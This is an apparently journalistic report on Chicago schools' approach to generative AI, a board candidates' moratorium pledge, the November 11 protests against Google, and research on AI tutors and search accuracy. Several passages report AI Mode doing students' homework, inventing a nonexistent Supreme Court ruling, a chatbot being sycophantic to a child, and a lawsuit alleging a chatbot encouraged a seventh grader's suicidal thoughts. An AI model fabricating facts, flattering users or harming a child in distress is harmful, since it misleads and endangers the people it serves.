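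### The plan to give high school students Gemini

Chicago Public Schools staff already had Gemini when the district considered turning it on for high school students through their Google Classroom accounts. Gemini is the district's approved chatbot, and staff can also use Microsoft Copilot and Gemini Notebook, according to the district's *AI Tools*.

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) first tested the Gemini chatbot with teachers in three schools, in a program called Gemini Early Adopters, as Eng reported in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year* (2026). CPS wanted to evaluate Google's tools before considering them for the whole district, according to its *Active Generative AI Pilots*. Students had no access during the test, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026). CPS could therefore find out whether teachers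 liked Gemini, but not whether students would learn from it or have it do their homework.

The district's AI committees doubted that schools were ready. CPS told Chalkbeat that the rollout had only been "an aspirational plan", and that it put the plan on hold in May after hearing from teachers. It wanted to focus on staff training and each school's readiness.

Teachers did not learn of this until the week before classes began on August 24. By then a parents' group, Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS), had been warning families about the rollout for about two weeks, and on August 13 it had given parents an online tool for writing to the district. The group's executive director, Cassie Creswell, a CPS parent, said the district was "on the verge of" putting a chatbot that could do homework on every high school student's Chromebook. A CPS spokesperson, Mary Ann Fergus, called this "inaccurate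 and highly misleading" and said the district was not installing chatbots for high schoolers, according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026).

IFPS welcomed the "rapid reversal" and suggested that it had helped bring about the cancellation. The organizers of the November protest wrote on their Action Network event page, *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, that CPS "hastily reversed" the rollout in August after an uproar from families.

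CPS probably did drop the plan in May, as it says. Fergus denied the rollout on August 18, five days after the letter-writing tool appeared, and a large district rarely changes its plans that fast. But parents had good reason to think the plan was still in place. On August 12, CPS was still telling teachers on its student access page that parents "will be able to opt-out" of generative AI in the classroom, which reads like preparation for a rollout. If CPS did drop the plan in May, it took three months to tell the teachers who would have had to carry it out. The parents' campaign may have influenced the announcement more than the decision itself.

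The district is still considering Gemini for students. It is now working with individual schools on "potential rollouts tailored to their specific needs", according to a CPS document that Eng quotes. A Chicago high school could get the chatbot this year without a citywide announcement.

### The pledge

IFPS could also put pressure on the district through the school board elections. Chicago's mayor has controlled its schools for nearly 32 years, and in November 2026 voters chose all 21 board members for the first time, one from each of 20 districts plus a president. Creswell told Chalkbeat that the group wanted to use these races to get specific commitments from candidates.

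In the "Pledge to Protect Human-Centered Education", candidates promised to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI, for which IFPS cited a 2026 Brookings report on the technology's risks to children. They also promised to appoint a chief privacy officer and to limit screen time in every grade, with no individual devices for students before third grade. Finally, they promised to stop the district from collecting biometric data, such as voice recordings, except where disability law requires it.

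Chalkbeat describes the moratorium as covering educators as well as students. That would make it stricter than the restrictions in New York City and Los Angeles, which still let teachers use AI for some of their work. In FOX Chicago's *Parent group pushes for tighter AI limits in Chicago schools*, Creswell argued for three years, saying the board needed time to hear from everyone affected and write protective policies. She called generative AI an "experimental technology" and said schools should not introduce it at all unless they could do so safely.

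By September 1, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed. They included most of those backed by the Chicago Teachers Union and some without its support, among them Jessica Biggs, a candidate for board president, and Che "Rhymefest" Smith.

Victor Henderson, who was also running for president, refused to sign the pledge because he worried it would keep students from learning about AI. Ellen Rosenfeld, who was running unopposed, shared many of IFPS's concerns but did not want to commit herself for years to such a sweeping document. Even Debby Pope, a board member who signed, said that an outright ban might make it harder to teach students about a technology they already use. This seems to be the strongest objection to the pledge, since a moratorium that covers educators could rule out a lesson in which a teacher shows a class how a chatbot gets things wrong. New York's policy avoids that problem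 by requiring AI lessons in high school.

Eng reported on November 9 that at least 11 of the people who won seats had signed. Eleven is the smallest majority of a 21-member board. Biggs won the presidency (Kelleher, 2026, *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*).

About half of the candidates and about half of the winners had signed the pledge, so signing does not appear to have helped or hurt them much. The result therefore does not show that voters supported the moratorium. The races also involved the teachers' union and the end of mayoral control, which many voters probably cared about more.

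### What the board can decide

The pledge is not binding, and with only 11 known signers, the moratorium could fail if one of them changed their mind. Members who share Pope's reservations could reasonably vote for a narrower measure.

Rosenfeld also said she was unsure how much authority the board had to impose such a policy. The state is unlikely to block one. In July the Illinois State Board of Education released a 400-page guide to AI in schools, but it is nonbinding and lets districts decide how to use the technology. The guide does not call for a moratorium, and it lists CPS's own AI guidebook as a model policy, the only one from Illinois. CPS cites this listing when critics accuse it of moving carelessly.

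A board policy could cover the software that CPS buys and what people may do on its devices, accounts and network. It could not cover a student's phone at home or make Google offer Search without AI, but the board could tell CPS to stop using Google Search if no AI-free version was available.

Mayoral control ends on January 15, 2027. In late August, Creswell had also asked the existing, partly elected board to consider restrictions that fall. Karen Zaccor, a board member who won reelection, told Eng that she and several parents' groups, including IFPS and Schools Beyond Screens, were drafting a resolution on privacy, screen time and generative AI. She planned to bring it to the board "in coming months". Its subjects closely match the pledge, but Eng does not report whether it would include a three-year moratorium or something weaker.

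### The block on chatbots

News reports from the week of the protest disagree about how far CPS had already gone in restricting generative AI. On November 9, Eng wrote that New York and Los Angeles had enacted moratoriums "but not CPS". Two days later, Seminera (2026) wrote in *Google warned school districts about disabling AI mode for its search engine* that the district had "recently blocked" students' access to generative AI, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account* covered the block alongside Google's threat to withdraw Search, so readers could easily think one was a response to the other.

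The block, or at least the policy behind it, is older than Google's announcement. On August 12, almost three months before Phillips's post, *Student Access to Generative AI*, a Chicago Public Schools guidance page for teachers, already stated that students "do not currently have direct access to generative AI at school". CPS may have tightened its filters in the fall, which would explain "recently", but Seminera gives no date and describes no new measure.

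The district's stated reason for the block is student safety. According to its guidance page, the cognitive and emotional risks of generative AI are "rightfully concerning", and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have not built safeguards that meet CPS's expectations for safety and equitable use. The page names Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, the same three products Seminera lists.

CPS gives a different explanation for its network block, saying that it blocks unapproved generative AI products mainly to protect data and avoid legal trouble. To get approval, a company must sign a contract promising not to store data from users' interactions or train its models on them. The network block cannot be what stops students from using Gemini, because teachers use it on the same network. CPS presumably turns Gemini off for student accounts in the Admin console, which fits CBS News's description of the block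 as applying to student accounts.

Anthropic already bars users under 18, so the block changes little for Claude. It matters more for ChatGPT, which OpenAI lets teenagers use from age 13 with a parent's consent, according to a table of age limits that Chicago Public Schools (CPS) gives its teachers. Neither the block nor the age limits stop students from using chatbots at home, as CPS acknowledges.

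Students can still work with generative AI if a teacher operates it. The guidance page suggests that a teacher set up a version of Gemini to answer as a character from a novel, project it on a screen and type in students' questions. A teacher can also turn a textbook chapter into a podcast with Gemini Notebook and play it in class, or generate an image by following students' directions. For younger children, CPS recommends activities that use paper and string instead of a computer to teach how AI works.

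The district is also piloting more specialized products, including PASTA AI and Parlay Ideas. PASTA AI scores students' written science answers and groups the students for reteaching. Parlay Ideas produces discussion topics and feedback for classes. Parents can refuse generative AI tools for their children, and Chicago Public Schools provides a sample form for this.

Eng and Seminera were therefore both right, because students could not open a chatbot at school but CPS had no moratorium. The block has no end date and doesn't apply to staff. Administrators can lift it one school at a time, which they would have to do for the Gemini rollouts the district is still discussing. A moratorium passed by the board would prevent them from lifting the block for three years.

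### The AI reading tutor

A moratorium would also cover software that the block does not. The best-known example is Amira, an AI reading tutor that listens to children read aloud. Students from kindergarten through 8th grade use it in many CPS elementary schools. The district calls Amira "evidence-based" and says it only supplements ordinary teaching. It told Chalkbeat that the tutor had shown promising results.

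IFPS objects that Amira records the speech of children as young as five. The biometric clause in the pledge partly targets products like Amira. Chicago was still defending Amira, which New York's moratorium covers.

According to a guide that IFPS wrote for CPS families, republished by the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, Amira's website says that the product uses Anthropic's Claude. If so, a Chicago second grader may be using Claude through a reading program while the district blocks Claude itself. This can be consistent, because a program that listens to a child read a set passage gives the child far less room to go off topic than an open chatbot does, and CPS can hold the program's maker to a contract. But if Amira does use Claude, "CPS blocks generative AI" is a misleading description of what happens in the district's classrooms.

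The guide lists at least 30 products in use in the district that may contain generative AI, from Adobe's design software to the program that manages college applications. IFPS says the list is partial and that it isn't sure which products belong on it. It blames CPS's public database, which does not reliably show parents whether a product includes generative AI.

### What CPS said about Google Search

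The block did not remove AI from Google's search results either. The protest organizers wrote that AI Mode and AI Overviews were part of every CPS student's Google account. Both are features of Search rather than the account, but CPS did not dispute that its students were getting AI Overviews.

On November 9 district officials told Eng that they had not yet decided how to respond to Google. They still had no plan by the evening of the protest, but a spokesperson had told Seminera that CPS was "actively exploring all options to independently suppress" the AI Overview at the top of Google's results. If the district could not give students the search engine without its AI feature, it would "look to other search solutions".

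"Independently" means that CPS would try to filter out the overviews itself, as Los Angeles reportedly does, rather than wait for Google to change its mind. The district would consider another search engine only if filtering failed. In the statement, CPS did not mention AI Mode or set a deadline. The lack of a deadline is understandable, given that Google did not plan to change anything until 2027.

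The next morning, the technology site TechSpot presented this as a much bolder position. Its article *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) opened by reporting that CPS "will simply use a different search solution". The article's quotations, taken from Seminera's report, do not support that. CPS's first choice was to keep Google Search and remove the AI. The headline has some basis, because the district did indicate that it would look elsewhere before accepting AI answers for its students. But it had not chosen a replacement, and it had made the statement to a reporter, not to Google. TechSpot acknowledged further down that CPS had "yet to respond to Google's announcement".

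## The protests of November 11

The rally outside Google's Chicago office was one of at least six on November 11. Parents' groups organized them in about a week. Much of what is known about them comes from announcements the organizers wrote beforehand, and reporters described the New York and Chicago rallies in more detail than the others.

### A campaign assembled in a week

Four Norms, a website that gives parents templates for local campaigns, issued the national call to protest on Monday, November 9, two days before the rallies. *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11* gave addresses and starting times in Cambridge, New York, Chicago, Boulder, Portland and Los Angeles, and named eight groups as organizers. Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS) headed the list. The others were the Distraction Free Schools Policy Project, Schools Beyond Screens, New York's AI Moratorium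 Coalition, Comix Action, Turning Life On, the Massachusetts AI Action Network and Oregon's OR Unplugged. None of the eight was a teachers' union, and Four Norms described every rally as organized by parents.

The Chicago organizers seem to have started the protests. They wrote on their Action Network page that Google had made its demand "this week", so they must have announced their rally within days of November 3. Four Norms and the New York organizers both wrote "last week". Organizers in Portland and Los Angeles then reused Chicago's title for their own sign-up pages. Boulder's entry on the national list had no working sign-up link, and Four Norms was still offering to add any city where a few parents could gather outside a Google office with signs.

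The organizers were reacting to both Google's announcement and a lawsuit. According to the Chicago page, a family sued Google on Thursday, November 5, over AI Mode, the chatbot inside Search. The family alleged that the chatbot had encouraged a seventh grader's suicidal thoughts for months on her school Chromebook. The national, Chicago and New York announcements all cited the case. November 11 was Veterans Day, when many students had no school, and Four Norms urged parents to bring their children.

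Four Norms called on school boards and elected officials to stop giving technology companies more say over schools than families and educators have. It did not ask Google for anything specific. It suggested that parents who couldn't attend write to their school board or superintendent and ask which AI tools were running on their child's school devices. Many parents would have trouble getting a full answer. In Chicago, IFPS itself could not tell which of the district's products contained generative AI.

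A vaguer demand probably made it easier for the groups to work together. IFPS wanted a three-year moratorium on generative AI in schools, parents in New York had petitioned for a two-year one, and Fairplay's coalition had called for five years. Four Norms did not mention a moratorium.

Carrillo and Schmitz later summarized the protesters' request as access to Search without AI. That fairly describes what Google itself could most easily have offered them, but none of the three announcements explicitly includes that request, and some people at the rallies wanted much more.

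The organizers also overstated what Google was threatening. Six days after Google said that schools could refuse Gemini and keep Search, Four Norms wrote that the company had told schools to "lift their AI bans or lose access to Google Search". This was still true for districts that banned all generative AI, but not for those that had refused only Gemini. The Chicago and New York organizers made the same mistake in nearly identical words, so some parents probably came to the rallies thinking that their schools would have to accept Gemini.

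### Chicago

The Chicago organizers asked people to gather at Mary Bartelme Park, at 115 S. Sangamon Street, from 3 p.m. They planned a press conference for 4 p.m. at Google's office at 309 N. Morgan Street, about half a mile north.

Seminera photographed IFPS protesting in the rain outside the office with Chicago Public Schools (CPS) students, parents and school board members. CBS News' *Protest against AI in schools, search block planned outside Google's Chicago office* had reported beforehand that teachers also planned to come. The size of the crowd is unclear.

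According to the summary under the CBS headline, people were protesting against Google's "restriction of Google search in schools" and the generative AI embedded in it. The "search block" in the headline was therefore the threatened loss of Google Search, which had not happened yet. The headline could be misread to mean that the protesters planned to block something, or that they objected to the district's block on student chatbots, which CBS News had also covered.

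Axios published Eng's article, "Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy", on the afternoon of November 9, two days before the rally outside the office. The headline makes it easy to mistake the article for a report of the rally.

Protesters in Chicago said "We don't want your Gemini," a line Chalkbeat used in its headline. The district had already dropped its plan to give students the Gemini chatbot, but the organizers also used the name for AI Mode and AI Overviews. In that sense, the slogan was aimed at the part of the policy that Google had not changed.

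The organizers also had local complaints. They wrote that dozens of applications approved for use in CPS were sharing student data with AI models made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that parents had "no knowledge or say" in it. Google could do little about most of that, since CPS chooses the applications. The school board members who attended have no power over Google's search page, but they can decide which software the district uses. One of their colleagues, Karen Zaccor, was already drafting a resolution on AI with IFPS and other parents' groups.

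Some of the protesters' allies did not want Google Search back at all. The Chicago page quotes Josh Golin, the executive director of Fairplay, who thought schools should use the opportunity to turn off AI and teach students that Google is "a surveillance and advertising company". Parents who agreed with Golin and parents who mainly wanted ordinary search results for homework both had reason to join the same protest, but only the first group would have welcomed the notice telling students that Search was unavailable. Seminera saw the rally as part of a wider argument about how far technology companies should be involved in public education.

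### New York City

The New York rally, called by AI Moratorium for NYC Schools (AIM), began at 3 p.m. outside St. John's Terminal, Google's headquarters in the city, at 550 Washington Street in Hudson Square. About 50 people came, according to *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), an eyewitness report with photographs.

Greg Pak, a comics writer, openly supports the protesters and ends one caption by asking readers to tell the mayor to cancel the city's AI pilots. His estimate of the crowd is still believable, because a sympathizer has no reason to understate its size. Four Norms had told its supporters, "Ten parents with signs is a story. Fifty is a movement." The New York protest just about met that low standard, though the city's schools have roughly 900,000 students.

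#### What AIM wanted from the city

AIM was older than the dispute over Search, and its first quarrel was with the city's education department. Kelly Clancy, one of its leaders, says it was founded in 2025. She writes in *A Week Inside*, a post on Fairplay's blog, that the department at that time let teachers use any AI in any grade as long as it met privacy standards she considered "dubious". Haimson (2026), who co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, complained in April that the department had put Gemini on TeachHub, its website for teachers, and was encouraging them to assign it to students.

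The city's September moratorium gave the coalition much of what it wanted for children up to 8th grade, but it did not cover high schools, where the city had approved five pilot programs. In its announcement of the rally, *Tell Google* (2026), AIM accused Google of trying to "blackmail us because of our strong AI protections" and complained that Google was funding several of the pilots the department planned to run.

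AIM did not say which pilots it meant or how much money was involved. Gemini is not one of the five approved products, so if AIM is right, Google is paying for schools to try software that other organizations make. Google's interest would be less direct than if it were selling the city its own chatbot, but the funding would still be awkward for a mayor who had accused the company of forcing AI into public schools.

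One member of the coalition held up a sign quoting Mayor Mamdani, who had said that no corporation should have the power to dictate how the city teaches its children. Pak took the sign as a reminder to the mayor as much as a rebuke to Google, and wrote that New Yorkers should make sure he "lives up to" his words, which to Pak meant canceling the pilots. The sign was a clever choice because Mamdani could hardly object to the quotation, but the pilots do not clearly contradict it, since the city chose them and can end them.

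#### Who spoke

Two of the speakers were state politicians:

- **David Siffert**, newly elected to the State Assembly, called for the state to regulate AI in schools. Losing Google Search did not trouble him much. As Pak paraphrases it, he said that schools could get rid of Google entirely and find another service.
- **Andrew Gounardes**, a state senator, described how he had turned against education technology when his own children started school. He was promoting his New York Focus Act, a bill to regulate screens, AI and other technology in classrooms.

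Siffert's position shows how little Google's threat worried some of its opponents. It also makes the November 3 announcement look less like blackmail, which works only if the victim wants to keep what he may lose. Teachers who use Google Search in their lessons every day might have disagreed with him.

Clancy spoke about the lawsuit and then about her own child. According to Pak, she said that the AI search in Google Classroom had talked to the child like a sycophantic chatbot instead of simply providing results. This sounds more like AI Mode, which is part of Search, than like anything in Classroom, although Gemini in Classroom is also a chatbot. The difference matters for the city because it can turn off only the chatbot in Classroom.

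The artists came with Comix Action, a group from the comics world. Ethan Sacks and Naomi Sacks spoke for the group. Elyssa East of Distraction Free Schools gave an interview to the local television station ABC 7, and a reporter from the radio station 1010 WINS was also there. Pak also lists the Alliance for Quality Education, Schools Beyond Screens, New York Communities for Change and a librarians' group.

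By Pak's account, the event was friendly. Children handed out flyers and carried homemade signs, one of which read "GOOGLE MAKES YOU STOOPID" with eyes drawn in the O's. A four-year-old took the microphone to say that she did not want AI to replace her school. Construction workers across the street cheered during Siffert's speech. Pak concluded from this that "everyone hates" AI, but cheers from one building site are weak evidence for that claim.

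#### Union members against their unions

Some people at the rally were protesting against teachers' unions as well as Google. Members of Class Struggle Education Workers, a left-wing group, carried a sign telling the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), which represents the city's teachers, to "stop the collaboration with AI-tycoons". Another sign called for workers' control of technology.

That same morning, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, the UFT's national parent, had praised Anthropic for agreeing to the two unions' AI standards for schools. Pak objected that she mentioned privacy but none of AI's other harms. This is a little unfair, since the unions said the agreement covered safety too. But the unions and AIM did disagree about AI in schools. A union that negotiates standards with an AI company expects schools to keep using AI, at least for some purposes, while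 AIM's slogan was "Get AI out of NYC Schools".

The large unions had not taken Google's side, however. On November 20, Education International, a worldwide federation of teachers' unions, published *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026). It reports that American education unions thought the company was undermining democratic decisions about education. More than two weeks after Google's correction, the piece still described the company as requiring schools to adopt its AI tools to keep its "search and education services", although Google had never threatened to take away Classroom or Docs.

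### Cambridge, Massachusetts

The first rally of the day was in Cambridge, next to Boston, where Google has an office at 355 Main Street. *RSVP Google Rally* (2026), the organizers' sign-up form, listed a program from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. People would meet at the Entrepreneur Walk of Fame in Kendall Square, walk to Google's building next door at 11:30 and stand on the sidewalk for speeches. The organizers planned a moment of silence for veterans before the speeches, and chanting and lunch after them.

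The organizers collected the names with a Google Form that came from an account belonging to the Becca Schmill Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. The foundation was not among the eight groups on the national list, though the Massachusetts AI Action Network was.

The organizers' program for the Cambridge protest named only one speaker, Matt Bach, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association (MTA), a union with 117,000 members. The next line read "TBD". Seminera and Pak confirm that the protest took place, and the Boston Globe covered it that day, but it is unclear how many people came or how closely the event followed the plan.

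The sign-up form's only demand was for something "better for our children". The Massachusetts Teachers Association's own position is much more definite. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026), from the same month as the rally, says that the state should keep AI out of public education "until we fully understand its risks and dangers". Taken literally, this would keep AI out of schools for a very long time, since nobody fully understands the risks of the technology that schools already use.

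In practice the union offers its local branches something more flexible. The toolkit has three sample resolutions for school committees, as Massachusetts calls its school boards:

1. a moratorium on AI that students use themselves;
2. the same moratorium, together with rules for approving and using other AI;
3. the rules for approval and use, without a moratorium.

A branch in a town that likes AI could therefore propose the third and still be following the union's campaign. The campaign also includes sample requests for information, a sample district policy, and a letter demanding that the employer bargain over AI, with accompanying contract language. Parents have no equivalent of the bargaining letter. A school committee can ignore a rally, but where the law requires it to bargain with its teachers, it can't ignore their demand.

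The union made these demands of local school committees and employers, not Google, and had been pursuing them before November. In *Educators, Parents Oppose an AI Intrusion into Public Schools*, an article for the union's members, McLennan (2026) describes how educators in Springfield organized when Alpha Schools, a private school network known for teaching with AI, tried to run a pilot at a middle school there. The article's main complaint is that companies introduce AI products that students and educators must opt out of, when they should have to opt in. Google had just satisfied the union on this one point, at least on paper, by turning its AI products off by default. The union and Google still disagreed about what a school should be able to keep after declining the AI products.

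### Portland, Boulder, Los Angeles and possibly Durham

Early reports made the protests look smaller than they were. Seminera, reporting from Chicago that evening, mentioned only Cambridge and Chicago. Pak's report the next day named seven places, including New York. Ten days after the protests, Carrillo and Schmitz counted six cities.

| City | Organizers' plan (local time) | Who reported a protest there | Crowd |
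|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 11 a.m., 355 Main Street | Seminera; Pak | Unclear |
| New York | 3 p.m., 550 Washington Street | Pak, who was there | About 50 |
| Portland, Oregon | 1 p.m., 555 SW Morrison Street | Pak | Unclear |
| Chicago | 4 p.m., 309 N. Morgan Street | Seminera, who was there | Unclear |
| Boulder, Colorado | 4 p.m., 2930 Pearl Street | Pak | Unclear |
| Los Angeles | 3:30 p.m., 340 Main Street, Venice | Pak | Unclear |
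| Durham | Not on the national list | Pak | Unclear |

The first rally was scheduled for 11 a.m. Eastern in Cambridge, and the last for 3:30 p.m. Pacific in Los Angeles.

The evidence for rallies in Portland, Boulder, Los Angeles and Durham is weak. Pak was in New York and could not have seen them, so he may have taken the names from the organizers' plans. NPR's count of six matches the number of cities on the Four Norms list, so the planned rallies probably went ahead, but a reporter could have taken that number from the list.

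The sources disagree about Durham. Four Norms was still accepting new cities on November 9, so parents in Durham may have joined in the last two days, which would make the correct count seven. NPR's count of six could also be right, if Pak was mistaken or the Durham protest was not at a Google office.

OR Unplugged presumably organized the Portland rally, since it is the only Oregon group on the national list. Protesters in Los Angeles had less to ask of their schools than protesters elsewhere, because the district's moratorium already covered every grade.

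## The protesters' case on learning and safety, and the evidence

The groups that protested on November 11 and their allies mostly agreed that the AI in Google Search did children's homework for them, gave them wrong answers and could harm a child already in distress. There is little doubt that it does the homework. It is much harder to say how far this sets students back, because researchers had run very few good trials in American schools by the time of the protests.

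### What AI Mode does with homework

For Common Sense Media's risk assessment *Google Search* (2026), testers gave AI Mode 180 homework assignments between May 19 and July 1, 2026, half of them math problem sets and half humanities essays. According to the assessment, which gave Search the nonprofit's lowest rating, AI Mode produced a complete answer that a student could hand in for every assignment. When testers uploaded one set of math problems, AI Mode returned a table of all the answers and offered to write out the steps for any of them. A student needs no special knowledge to do this, since Search switches to AI Mode automatically when someone attaches a photo or file.

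The methodology section names the two types of assignment but not their grade levels or sources. Its prompt counts combine results from different test accounts, so the 180 may include some worksheets more than once. Neither problem matters much with a result this lopsided, because any working restriction on doing children's homework should have stopped AI Mode on at least a few of the 180.

The testers counted an answer as a success if it was complete and ready to submit, whatever grade a teacher might have given it. No children took part. The test shows that a student can get homework done this way, but not how many students do so or what they would have learned by doing the work themselves. Common Sense Media and José Antonio Bowen, who spoke to Rogelberg, share the view in Fairplay's April statement that children learn by working through difficulty. That sensibly explains why getting homework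 done this way might do harm, but measuring how much would take a trial.

The testers set up accounts for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old through Family Link, Google's parental control service, rather than using school accounts. This is a small weakness, because Google has confirmed that education accounts get the same AI in Search. Google's main objection was that it could not reproduce or verify many of the responses, as PBS News reported in *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. The objection is fair for some of the stranger answers, since the same question can produce different replies, but weak for the homework result, which anyone with a worksheet and a phone can check.

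Google has a better answer in Guided Learning, which will become the default chatbot in Google Classroom, according to *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* (Meltzer, 2026). In January, testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) thought the mode showed promise in the school version of Gemini, but the chatbot still completed homework and essays. Because students can leave the mode, making it the default will mostly help those who never look for another and will do little to stop those who want the chatbot to write their essays.

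### Whether students learn less

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published the best-known trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, in 2025. They randomly assigned classrooms in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 high school students in all, to one of three ways of practicing math. Some students used an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version, which gave hints that teachers had helped prepare and avoided giving the answer. The rest had only their textbooks and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

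During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the tutoring version did about as well as those without AI.

This result strongly supports the protesters' view of AI Mode, which behaved in the homework test much like the ordinary chatbot. The students also did not think they had learned less, so a school can't rely on teenagers to notice the problem. But the trial covered one subject in one school, over a few practice sessions, with a model that is now several years old. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in math, which would probably raise the practice scores further, but the effect on exam results is unclear.

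Other trials point in roughly the same direction, but less clearly. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review from March, found only 20 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect among more than 800 papers. Students did better on math practice, programming projects and writing while they had AI, but the results were mixed when they had to work without it. Tutoring tools that gave step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers looked more promising than general chatbots.

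None of the 20 papers was a high-quality study of students in American K-12 schools. Much of the research involved adults or took place in other countries, and some of it consisted of a single 20-minute experiment. In an update published on November 10, the day before the protests, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) counted 52 papers, including five new studies of students in American schools. They thought the findings could guide school leaders but warned against applying them broadly across the country (*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, November edition). The same day, Sarah Schwartz (2026) reported in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that a review of new research had found some uses of AI more promising than others, almost all with caveats.

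Several recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into one average, rate AI in education highly. But *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a new review found these papers deeply flawed. Pooling weak studies does not correct their flaws. If most of the studies tested students who still had the chatbot open, the average would mostly reflect what the chatbot could do rather than what the students had learned. School boards should therefore be wary of a salesperson who quotes a single large figure for AI's effect on learning.

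### Google's trials of its own tutors

Google has run its own randomized trials, and they are better evidence than most school software companies offer. The largest involved 1,763 students at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, according to Google's technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The researchers preregistered the trial, committing to a plan before seeing the results. They randomly assigned 48 math classrooms either to use Guided Learning or to continue with regular lessons, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*. Ghahramani (2026) writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that Google's partner was Fab AI and that the country's education ministry supported the trial.

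After eight weeks, the students with Guided Learning scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in math than the others, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026). That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, a good result for eight weeks.

The effect is also reported as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. Dividing 0.258 standard deviations by those figures shows that students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year, which is partly why the number of years is so large. An American district should not expect the same number of years, so the 0.258 figure is more useful to it.

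The trial is evidence that Guided Learning can help, and it weakens the argument that generative AI always does students' thinking for them. It is less relevant to the dispute over Search. The students used Guided Learning as part of a class and were compared with students in ordinary lessons, in schools with far fewer resources than most American ones. A student at home in Chicago can leave the mode whenever it becomes annoying. The students who were already strongest also gained the most, so a district that adopted the tool to help struggling students might see the gap grow.

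Google's other trial, in Britain, involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 who received math tutoring by chat on a platform called Eedi. Some worked only with human tutors, and others had short sessions with LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, while experienced teachers supervised it. Students who worked with LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve new problems on later topics than those who had only human tutors, according to Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning*. Factual errors appeared in 0.1% of LearnLM's messages.

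That result is encouraging, particularly because the comparison was with human tutors rather than no tutoring. But Google itself calls the trial exploratory, and 165 students are too few to settle the question. The result may also have depended on the teachers, whereas nobody supervises a child's conversation with AI Mode.

None of these trials tested Google Search, but together they suggest that schools should prefer tutors that withhold answers over chatbots that give them, and should choose tutors that students can't easily leave. This supports the Guided Learning setting that Google plans for Search, if the setting works. It doesn't support leaving AI Mode open to children in the meantime, or the ban on every kind of generative AI that some of the protesters wanted.

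### How often the answers are wrong

Eng says a New York Times analysis from April 2026 found that AI Overviews were inaccurate about 10% of the time. She does not explain how the newspaper chose its questions or judged the answers. Those choices can greatly affect the result, because AI answers are much more reliable on some kinds of questions than on others.

Common Sense Media's testers got similar results with simple facts and worse ones with harder questions:

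| Type of question | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a known answer, such as who holds an office | Right 85% to 90% of the time | Right 90% to 100% of the time |
| News from the past few days | Fully accurate about 75% of the time | Fully accurate about 75% of the time |
| Questions that assume something false | Corrected the mistake about 50% of the time | Corrected the mistake about 80% of the time |

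The last row is probably the most important for schools, because students often have mistaken ideas about what they are looking up. When a tester asked about a Supreme Court ruling on student data privacy "last Thursday", the AI Overview described a unanimous decision and named a defendant, but the Court had made no such ruling. A librarian might have told a student who asked the same question that the case did not exist.

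Because students search a lot, even a 10% error rate is likely to give them some wrong answers. Suppose a student gets 20 AI answers while working on a project, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the student has about an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer and would get two on average.

It is unrealistic to assume the errors are independent. A student usually makes several searches about one subject, and an AI that gets one fact about it wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. Errors would cluster, so more students would finish a project without any and a few would get many, though the average would still be two in 20. Google also doesn't show an AI Overview for every search, so 20 AI answers may take well over 20 searches.

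A wrong answer does the most damage when the student can't tell it is wrong. Common Sense Media found that the general background was usually right but the details were not, which makes mistakes hard to spot. Its testers also repeated identical history questions and got materially different answers 43% of the time, though 92% of the history answers were at least adequate. A teacher can warn a class about an error in a shared textbook, but doesn't know which AI answers each student has read.

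Links under the answer are supposed to help with this. The testers checked more than 2,100 of them and found that 29% led to platforms such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, where anyone can post. About 30% led to high-quality sources such as universities and government agencies. A Reddit thread can be right, but Google displays all the links the same way, so a child gets little help in judging which sources are reliable.

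Neither the 10% figure nor the Common Sense Media test compares AI Overviews with ordinary search, so neither shows that students end up with more false beliefs from AI Overviews than from the links underneath. The web has many wrong pages, and students without AI Overviews would sometimes believe them. Critics can reasonably reply that choosing between links teaches students to judge sources, a skill schools want them to have.

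Google responds mostly by warning users that AI can make mistakes. It reminds teenagers more often than adults, though the testers found that the warning did not always appear. The AI's answers will probably become more accurate as the models improve. This would resolve the complaint about errors but make the homework problem slightly worse, since students would have even less reason to check the work before handing it in.

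### Tests with children in distress

The most serious complaint is about safety. Common Sense Media looked at five kinds of severe harm, which it calls "Red Lines":

- suicide and self-harm;
- sexual exploitation and fake images or voices;
- access to dangerous substances;
- disordered eating;
- reinforcing beliefs that have lost touch with reality, as in psychosis.

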